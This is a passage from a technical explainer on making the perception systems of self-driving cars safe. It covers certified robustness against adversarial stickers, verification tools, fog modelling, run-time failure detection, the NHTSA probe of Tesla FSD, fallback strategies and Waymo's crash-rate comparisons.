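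The wider network may be the more robust of the first two, since its certified accuracy would reach 74.6% if all undecided images turned out to be safe. The loss of clean accuracy is severe. At the same limit of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network is more than 90% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Differences in network size and training data may explain part of the gap, but a car could not use a sign classifier that is right only 57% of the time.

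### Randomised smoothing and stickers

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and uses the label the network gives most often. Small changes to the original image have little effect on how often the network gives each label because the noise is much larger than the change.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference for the method. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

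$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 input values, changes each one by $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255.

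A sticker concentrates its changes in one place. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 values and can change each by up to 1, so the total change can have a length of $\sqrt{7{,}500}$, or about 87, which is 135 times the certified radius. Even changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 exceeds the radius. A patch that changed all its values equally would have to change each by less than two brightness levels to stay within the radius, which would make it practically invisible.

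Adding more noise would not solve the problem. Even if the network labelled 99.9% of noisy copies correctly, certifying the whole patch would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28, when pixel values run only from 0 to 1. No network could recognise a sign through that much noise. A manufacturer that presents a smoothing certificate as protection against stickers is therefore relying on a guarantee for the wrong threat model.

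*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing works with any network design, while most formal methods are limited to networks much smaller than those in practical use. But smoothing was designed for classification, and its probabilities have to be estimated from samples. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image and leaves a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of a false certificate. At 10 frames per second, 10,000 passes per image would mean 100,000 passes per second for one camera.

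*LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. This gives a guarantee without random sampling, and it now works for networks with billions of weights. It is still better suited to small changes across the image than to bold stickers.

### Certificates made for patches

A certificate for patches has to allow any change within a small area. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, achieve this by covering parts of the image. They choose a set of masks such that at least one will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. The software then works as follows:

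1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, use that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every possible second mask.
3. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, use it. If none does, use the majority label.

Suppose the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that hides the patch then gives the correct label, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. Step 3 rejects any wrong minority label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The attacker therefore cannot make the defence output a wrong label, even with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Engineers can check this condition in advance on labelled images, with 630 pairs to check per image if there are 36 masks.

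On ImageNet, the method was 83.9% accurate on clean images and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, such a patch is about 32 by 32 pixels, smaller than the one in the smoothing example. Engineers can improve the result by training the network on masked images, because the certificate depends on the network's accuracy on images with two masks applied (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023).

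For traffic signs, the patch must be small compared with the sign. If a patch is half as wide as the sign, two masks large enough to hide the patch can cover half of the sign's face, and the network may no longer recognise the sign. Engineers also have to assume a maximum patch size. Because the check needs the correct label, they can use it to estimate protection on the road but not to guarantee that a particular frame is safe.

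Some methods guarantee only that the system will detect a harmful patch, not that it will find the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to some images that the network misclassifies. Detection is useful if the car can respond safely, but an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose. Xiang and colleagues warn that this can disable a system with no human to take over, such as a driverless car.

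### Why aircraft collision avoidance was easier

The best-known success in neural network verification involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 experimental networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Each network outputs one of five recommendations, such as a strong left turn. Roughly, one requirement is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

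In 2017, researchers used the Reluplex tool to prove properties of these networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this as evidence that proofs are practical for small networks, but notes that the computation required grows exponentially with network size. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds each.

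This was feasible because there were only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angles and speeds, then divide those ranges into smaller pieces to get tighter bounds. Halving the range of each input gives 32 pieces, while doing the same for an image with 150,528 values gives $2^{150{,}528}$.

The proofs covered only single pieces of advice, not whole encounters. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 closed-loop analysis titled "Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe". A network can satisfy every property engineers specified and still direct two aircraft through a series of turns that ends in a collision.

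### What verifiers can do in 2026

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the competition's main track by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a wrong answer. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

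These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks closest to driving and flight, along with VGG16, a large image classifier:

| Task | Number of inputs | Proved | Disproved | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Classifying German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,300 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Detecting objects with a reduced YOLO network | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG16 | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
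| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |

VGG16 has 138 million weights, so a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. The size of the permitted change also matters, and some of the VGG16 cases changed only one pixel. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree. The YOLO detector was adversarially trained, but its images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

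The most discouraging result for driving is on traffic signs, where no tool proved robustness in a single case. The networks used simplified weights suited to small computers, and the benchmark covers only three images per network, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. The result does not show that a carmaker's network would fail, but a tool's high score across the competition is little evidence that it can prove robustness for road signs.

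In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) studied larger camera movements. They used the exact geometry of how a flat object, such as a sign or runway, changes shape in the image when the camera moves. For traffic signs, they could not certify any of 100 images against rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to 1 metre. For a network that reports whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images against 10-centimetre movements and 1% against 1-degree rotations.

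Some of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, and the bounds include some images that no camera position would produce, so the network may still be right about an image that was not certified. The runway network was also not trained for robustness. Still, an ordinary bump turns a car's camera by more than a degree, so these proofs do not yet cover normal driving.

### Can anyone define fog?

A proof requires a precise set of inputs, and there is no agreed mathematical description of fog, a new type of vehicle or an unusual construction layout. Allowing larger changes to every pixel in order to cover bad weather quickly makes the task impossible. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, halving a pixel at 0.8 changes it by 0.4. If every pixel may change by 0.4 in either direction, any image with values between 0.1 and 0.9 can become uniform grey, and no network can find a pedestrian in a uniform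 grey image.

One reply is to describe the condition with a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Rotation, brightness and contrast have exact formulas, so a proof can cover every value in a range. For weather, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used the CARLA driving simulator to make pairs of images from the same camera position, one clear and one with fog, darkness or low sun. They blended each pair with a single number $s$, from 0 for clear to 1 for the full condition:

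$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x_{\text{condition}}-x_{\text{clear}}\big)$$

They then calculated the most that each condition, at any strength, could shift the steering of four small networks on average along a route. They certified a network if the shift was too small to use up the car's 67-centimetre margin within the lane. Each calculation took a few minutes.

On a simulated highway, all six verdicts for fog, darkness and low sun matched what happened when the networks drove. The researchers had used the same highway to set one of the numbers in their limit, which weakens this evidence. On a second road, four of six verdicts matched. In the other two cases, the network drove safely but the proof failed, because the calculation let the fog or darkness change strength independently at each of 133 positions.

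The method also found possible failures between the usual test conditions. For a network trained only in clear weather, the calculated steering shift was 37% of the limit in low sun at full strength, but 187% at 60% strength. Ghalan and colleagues use this result to explain why the car left its lane. But the car drove in low sun at full strength, where the calculated shift was within the limit, so something else probably contributed. They have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

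Blending a foggy image with a clear one also fails to reproduce thinner fog, because it makes distant pedestrians too easy to see. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 metres and 17% at 60 metres. An equal blend with a clear image raises these figures to 74% and 58%, but uniform fog that left 74% at 25 metres would leave only about 48% at 60 metres. A proof about the blend could therefore miss a failure in real fog.

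A physical formula is not always better. Ghalan and colleagues tried one that reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also had to leave out rain because its random streaks could not be represented as a range between two fixed images.

Another approach is to include an image generator in the proof. One competition benchmark combines a network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead with another that estimates its distance. Only five numbers vary, including the distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and disproved 12. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates bounds on the images that a three-dimensional model of a scene can produce when the camera or scene is uncertain. With either approach, engineers don't have to define the change in the image themselves, but they do have to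 check against real recordings that the generator or scene model can produce the images a real camera would record. The proof therefore still depends on testing.

None of these methods covers a vehicle or construction layout that nobody put into the model. For now, proofs are more useful for parts of the car whose inputs are few and well defined. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of the competition's adaptive cruise control cases, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for the other 16. Engineers might also prove that a braking controller responds correctly whenever a pedestrian's reported position is within one metre of the actual position. They would still need road tests to find out how often the perception network is that accurate.

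## Detecting failure on the road and falling back safely

A perception network will sometimes fail on the road, however well engineers test it. The car then has to notice the failure and respond in time by slowing down, stopping or alerting a driver. Even a failure detector that seems accurate can give mostly false alarms, and a needless stop on a freeway can cause a fatal crash. US regulators are investigating Tesla's driver assistance because cars that crashed in glare, fog or dust gave a warning only just before the crash, or not at all.

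### Confidence and disagreement

A perception network usually gives each object a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the network is right, so that 90% of the objects it reports with 90% confidence are real. To check this, engineers sort $n$ outputs into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

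Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in group $b$. If the network is overconfident, engineers can divide its raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With $T=2$, a raw score of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. They choose $T$ using recordings that the network did not train on.

Calibrated confidence helps with ambiguous objects that resemble those in the recordings, such as a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk. It does not help with confident errors, because dividing every score by the same number $T$ leaves their order unchanged. A wrong answer with a score of 4 still ranks above a right answer with a score of 3. A value of $T$ chosen in clear weather may also be wrong in fog, and a pedestrian whom the network never detects has no score.

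Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If two networks each give a 50% probability of a pedestrian, the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned different rules for such images, often because the training data contained few of them. The following measure separates the two cases:

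$$D = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ networks' probabilities. $D$ is 0 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. It is also 0 when every network makes the same confident mistake, as Vassilev and colleagues' five detectors did when they all missed a stop sign. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

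### Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting data

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising at run time that an input is unlike the training data. One common method uses the network's features, which are the numbers it calculates before its final output. Engineers record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features over the training data. For each new image with features $z$, the car then calculates

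$$d^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The car raises an alarm when $d^2$ passes a threshold, which engineers might set so that 1% of ordinary images trigger the alarm.

This can catch dense smoke or a cracked lens even if nobody tested for them. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A strange billboard may set off the alarm even though the network detects everyone standing in front of it. A flooded road may look enough like an ordinary wet road to cause no alarm.

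Comparing sensors can reveal that one of them has failed. If the lidar detects a solid object where the camera network reports free road, at least one is wrong. The car's software must still determine which, and the comparison reveals nothing if both miss the object. Small timing errors can also create false conflicts. At 50 km/h, a delay of 50 milliseconds between two sensors shifts the apparent position of a stationary object by about 70 cm.

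The car can also check for consistency over time, because real objects do not vanish or jump. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing the pedestrian's label for more than four seconds. A car could slow down when labels are this unstable, even if it cannot determine which label is right. This check misses stable errors, such as a person who never appears in the output or an adversarial patch that works in every frame. It can also miss fog that thickens slowly.

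### Measuring visibility directly

A car can also measure how far its sensors can see, whether or not there is anyone to detect. In fog with visibility $V$, contrast falls with distance $R$ roughly as $e^{-3R/V}$. If lane markings 50 metres ahead have half the contrast of identical markings at 10 metres, then

$$V=\frac{3\,(50-10)}{\ln 2}\approx 173\text{ metres}$$

A map provides another way to measure how far the camera can see. If the camera usually recognises a certain sign from 80 metres but today does so only from 40, something is reducing its range. Software can also look for dirt, which stays in the same place in the image while the road moves.

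Direct measures of visibility can detect a gradual decline before the network has missed a person. They produce a number that the car can compare with the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and use to choose a safe speed. They do not detect attacks or unfamiliar objects in clear air, and they may miss a fog bank that begins beyond the measured stretch of road. Snow can also cover lane markings.

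### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception fails in 1 of every 10,000 scenes. A detector catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other scenes. In a million scenes there are 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 scenes in which nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

If each scene lasts one second, the car gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To catch 95% of failures and have half its alarms be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 good scenes. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes it miss more failures.

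The same detector can be much more useful in other circumstances:

| Situation, per million scenes | Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All driving, one detector | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All driving, two independent detectors must agree | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Fog, with a failure in 1 of 100 scenes, one detector | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

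The second row is optimistic, because a strange billboard may confuse both detectors. The third row assumes that the detector works as well in fog as in other conditions, which engineers would have to test. Still, an alarm is more credible when a separate measurement shows poor visibility, so the car should respond more strongly to both signals together than to either alone.

### Detecting attacks on end-to-end systems

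Checks that compare reported objects may not work on an end-to-end system, because it may output only a path. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end systems in the CARLA simulator on a 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic. They simulated three camera attacks that blurred the image, added faint patterns meant to look like objects, or added coloured stripes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

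| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| False objects in every frame, stronger version | 5 | 50 |
| Strong stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 13 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second removed most of Transfuser's score. The results for stripes are erratic, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The scores could come from single runs, in which one collision or running one red light makes a large difference, so they show that the systems can fail but not reliably how often.

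Sahu and colleagues then trained a small detector to classify the images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks. It compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. On a route not used in training, it classified all 4,450 samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics chip. A method based on out-of-distribution detection recognised all the blurred images but labelled more than 99% of the normal ones as having stripes.

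The perfect score does not show that the detector would work this well on the road. The detector was tested on the same three attacks it had trained on, and the attackers knew nothing about it. An attacker who knew about the detector might find images that fool both it and the driving system, although producing them with sound or electromagnetic signals would be difficult. The test also included only 1,780 normal samples. With no false alarms among them, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 3 ÷ 1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 images a second, that could still mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. This calculation also assumes independent samples, but samples from one route are not fully independent. The researchers did not connect the detector to a driving system, so it is unknown whether its alarms would have prevented any crashes.

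### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system, so a person must supervise it at all times. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It then relied on cameras and added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The regulator opened a preliminary investigation that October, after reports of four such crashes. When it closed that stage on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

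NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and the update probably would not have changed the other six.

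The regulator believes that nine crashes may be an undercount, because Tesla described limits in its data and labels that prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far FSD drove in similar conditions.

NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, the agency raised concerns about both the original and updated detection systems and added six recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The 18 months would end in September 2027.

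NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, 2026, contains 24 requests. One is for the messages, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already submitted. NHTSA wants this material because the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss, but this is a guess from the document's title, since its contents are not public.

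NHTSA also requests the evidence needed to judge the detection system: how many failures it caught and missed, how many false alarms it gave, and where Tesla set its thresholds. It asks whether changes to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards. Another request concerns 15 public statements about FSD, including Tesla's claim that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such claims have less reason to prepare to take over.

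Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Tesla's answer about that document, of a recall, or of the end of the investigation. Tesla may have answered confidentially. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier reply in the case has no public version.

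### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Using several types of sensors provides redundancy. Radar still works in fog and glare that blind a camera, so a car with both has another chance to detect a stopped vehicle. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that removing radar could lead to crashes when rain or sun blinded the cameras.

Musk mainly argues that conflicting signals can make a car less safe. In messages published by Electrek, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He accepted that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek replies that these radars are now widely available.

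A simple calculation shows when Musk's argument holds. Suppose a camera measures distance with a typical error of 1 metre and a poor radar with an error of 4 metres, and the errors are independent. If the software takes a plain average, the error rises to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2+4^2}}{2}\approx 2.1\text{ metres}$$

If it weights each measurement by its reliability, the error falls slightly below the camera's own:

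$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/1^2+1/4^2}}\approx 0.97\text{ metres}$$

The radar therefore does harm only when the software gives it too much weight. But in glare the camera's error might rise to 10 metres, and the same radar would then be very valuable. The benefit depends on whether the software can identify the more reliable sensor at that moment.

Deciding when to brake involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the camera misses 1% of obstacles and causes one false stop per 10,000 km, while the radar misses 5% and causes ten. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.05% of obstacles, assuming the sensors' errors are independent, but makes up to 11 false stops. Braking only when both report one leads to very few false stops, but the car then misses about 6% of obstacles.

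Cost and scale also favour cameras. If extra sensors cost $500 per car, for example, fitting them to 3.2 million vehicles would cost $1.6 billion. A company with cheaper hardware can sell more cars and collect recordings of more rare events. A robotaxi operator can spread the cost of its sensors over thousands of paid trips, which makes expensive hardware easier to justify.

More recordings cannot restore a signal that glare has removed, so a camera-only car needs to recognise the loss and slow down or stop. The nine crashes suggest that Tesla's system did not do this reliably. The evidence does not show how many of the crashes radar would have prevented, because that also depends on how the software would have used it. For a driverless car that has to operate in fog, using several kinds of sensor is still safer.

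### When sensors fail together

Redundancy helps less when the same condition weakens several sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and all the misses happen in fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses 10% of pedestrians in fog. Even if their errors in fog are otherwise independent, the share of all pedestrians that both miss is

$$0.01\times 0.1\times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$$

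Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give $10^{-6}$, which is a hundred times too low because both sensors fail in the same weather. The error is easy to make because an average rate doesn't show when each sensor fails.

Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. Mud can cover a camera and a lidar mounted side by side, and a loose bracket can misalign both. A power fault or an overloaded computer can stop every sensor's data from reaching the planner. If engineers used lidar to label the camera's training images, the camera network may have learned the lidar's mistakes.

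The software that combines the sensors can also be a shared weakness. Sahu and colleagues attacked only Transfuser's cameras, yet continuous blur reduced its score almost to zero even though its lidar data remained intact. BEVFusion, by contrast, depended almost entirely on lidar. In both cases, the network could not use the other working sensor well enough alone.

Engineers should therefore test the whole system with each sensor degraded, and with several degraded at once. They can also give one sensor a separate path to the brakes, such as a simple radar system that stops the car for a large object directly ahead. This path would still work if the main network failed, but it needs its own limit on false alarms.

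### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on what the car can still detect and on the traffic around it.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and leave more space | Visibility is falling but still usable | Faster traffic may hit the car from behind |
| Pull over | The car can still check the roadside | It may hit a person or object there |
| Stop in the lane | The car has no safe path ahead | Other vehicles may hit it or have no way past |
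| Hand over to a driver | The driver is alert and has several seconds | The driver may react too late |
| Ask remote staff for help | The car has already stopped or is moving slowly | Staff may receive the same degraded images |

Stopping is not always safe. If fog makes a car stop in a freeway lane, the fog also makes the car harder for other drivers to avoid. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, and a driver behind at 70 mph takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 129 metres to stop, and would hit the stationary car at about 41 mph.

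Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a freeway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a Tesla that stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at night. A truck hit it and pushed it into another truck. In Arizona, a pickup hit the back of a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway just after 3 a.m. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was on in both cars.

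The reason for the stops is not public. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, reports that Florida troopers could not explain the first one, and Tesla redacted the accounts of both crashes in its filings. A false alarm, a response to an inattentive driver or something else could have caused the stops. The crashes show what can happen when a car stops in a live lane, but they don't establish that a perception alarm made either car stop.

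The alarm rate helps determine the response. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is right, $H_{\text{continue}}$ the expected harm from driving on during a real failure, and $H_{\text{stop}}$ the expected harm from stopping. If driving on is harmless when the alarm is false, stopping is better when

$$q\,H_{\text{continue}} > H_{\text{stop}}$$

With the detector that is right in 0.94% of its alarms, stopping is justified only if driving on during a real failure would be more than 106 times as harmful as stopping. That could be true on an empty street near a school, but not on a busy freeway. If the alarm is false, slowing slightly does much less harm than stopping, so the car can slow down after a weak alarm and stop only on stronger evidence. Needless stops also delay the car. Interfuser's safety controller probably helped it under attack, but without any attack, Interfuser stopped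 needlessly so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

A car also needs some perception to carry out its fallback. While its sensors work, it can keep updating a stopping path to follow if they fail. Braking from 50 km/h at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. A pedestrian can walk more than 6 metres in that time, and so could enter a path that was clear when braking began. A separate sensor that can trigger harder braking makes the stop much safer.

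### Warning a driver in time

A driver who receives a warning has to look up, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and act. The model driver in the guidance to UN Regulation No. 157 is already watching the road, takes 1.15 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 0.774 g. At 70 mph, or 31 m/s, even this driver needs about 100 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle. At that speed the car covers 100 metres in 3.2 seconds, so braking alone cannot prevent the crash if the warning comes when the car is less than 3.2 seconds from the vehicle.

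If a distracted driver takes, say, five seconds to start braking, the distance rises to about 220 metres and the warning has to come seven seconds ahead. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, neither the driver nor the camera can see the stopped vehicle that early. The car therefore has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before there is anything to avoid. Direct measures of visibility are useful for driver assistance because a warning that waits until the system loses track of a vehicle ahead comes too late.

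The driver may not realise that they need to take over. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a driver with a visor still sees the road clearly. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and switch off.

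The form of the warning also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why. A driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent yellow message. But drivers would soon ignore a chime that sounded every 100 seconds and was right less than 1% of the time. The car could start slowing at the first sign of poor visibility and sound the chime only if the problem lasts. Slowing from 70 mph to 45 would cut the distracted driver's stopping distance from 220 metres to about 127.

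## Deciding on release and monitoring the fleet

Before release, a manufacturer has to combine its test results, training records and run-time safeguards into one argument that the car is safe enough. "Safe enough" can mean safer than human drivers on average, or free of unreasonable risk in every situation the manufacturer could foresee. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet California barred them from freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones.

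### One branch of a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. No test could support the claim "the car does not hit pedestrians in fog", because it is absolute. A more realistic claim is that, at up to 50 km/h and with visibility of 100 to 200 metres, the risk stays within the error budget. That claim depends on at least four others:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption to attack |
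|---|---|---|
| The system reports pedestrians before they are 25 metres away, with at most 2.5 misses per 100,000 | 120,000 foggy encounters without a miss, plus training records | The encounters are independent, and testers know about every miss |
| The car stops in time after a report | Braking tests on a track | Real roads have as much grip as the track |
| The car slows or stops if visibility falls below 100 metres | Tests of the run-time visibility monitor in thicker fog | The monitor and the network do not fail together |
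| The cars in service behave like the car that passed the tests | Version records, repeated tests and fleet logs | Fog still accounts for 1% of encounters |

An assessor can use the training records to check that the developers kept the test recordings out of the training data and that the fog data came from more than a few places, but the records don't prove that the network works in fog.

The 25-metre deadline assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s², but it may not be able to in fog, when roads are often wet. At 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It would hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h, even though the perception network had met its requirement.

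The monitor may also depend on the same camera as the network. If a software fault froze the camera image, both could keep reporting a clear road. An assessor should look for missing claims too. This branch does not cover the danger that a slow car in fog poses to the traffic behind it, so the safety case needs another branch for it.

### Two rules for accepting risk

Under one acceptance rule, a car may be released if it is safer than human drivers overall. Under another, it must also pose no unreasonable risk in any foreseeable situation. These invented figures for injury crashes per million miles show how a car can pass the first rule and fail the second:

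| Situation | Share of miles | Human drivers | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Fog | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| All driving | 100% | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The car has 78% fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many in fog. The manufacturer knows about the extra risk in fog and could reduce it, so that risk is hard to call reasonable.

A supporter of the first rule could reply that delaying release also leads to injuries, since there are about 287 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that human drivers cover instead of this car. But the manufacturer could release the car for use outside fog and leave the foggy miles to human drivers. The overall rate would then fall to 0.6, which is lower than if the car drove everywhere.

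That solution works only if the car can avoid the dangerous situation. A car that is bad at detecting people in wheelchairs cannot avoid every street they might use. Regulators would then have to decide whether a large benefit for most people justifies a higher risk for a few.

The second rule is also problematic because anyone who divides driving into enough narrow situations will find one in which the car does worse than a person. The rule is workable only if what counts as "unreasonable" depends on how severe the harm is, how often the situation occurs and how easily the manufacturer could reduce the risk.

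### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
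| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over that distance, the human rate would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, whoever was at fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect where its cars drive most within each city. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

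This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the UN's "competent and careful" driver.

The comparison is also a weak test of safety in rare conditions. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected from human drivers. If 1% of the expected crashes would have happened in fog, human drivers would have had about one crash in fog. Waymo's cars could be five times as dangerous in fog and add only four or five crashes to their total. The overall reduction would still be close to 90%.

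Waymo uses its safety case, not these figures, to decide whether the system is ready for release. It describes the figures as a retrospective check.

### What critics dispute

In February 2026, the US campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticised Waymo's earlier figures in a letter to a Senate committee (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). The group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved a car without passengers, which lowers the injury rate because nobody inside can get hurt.

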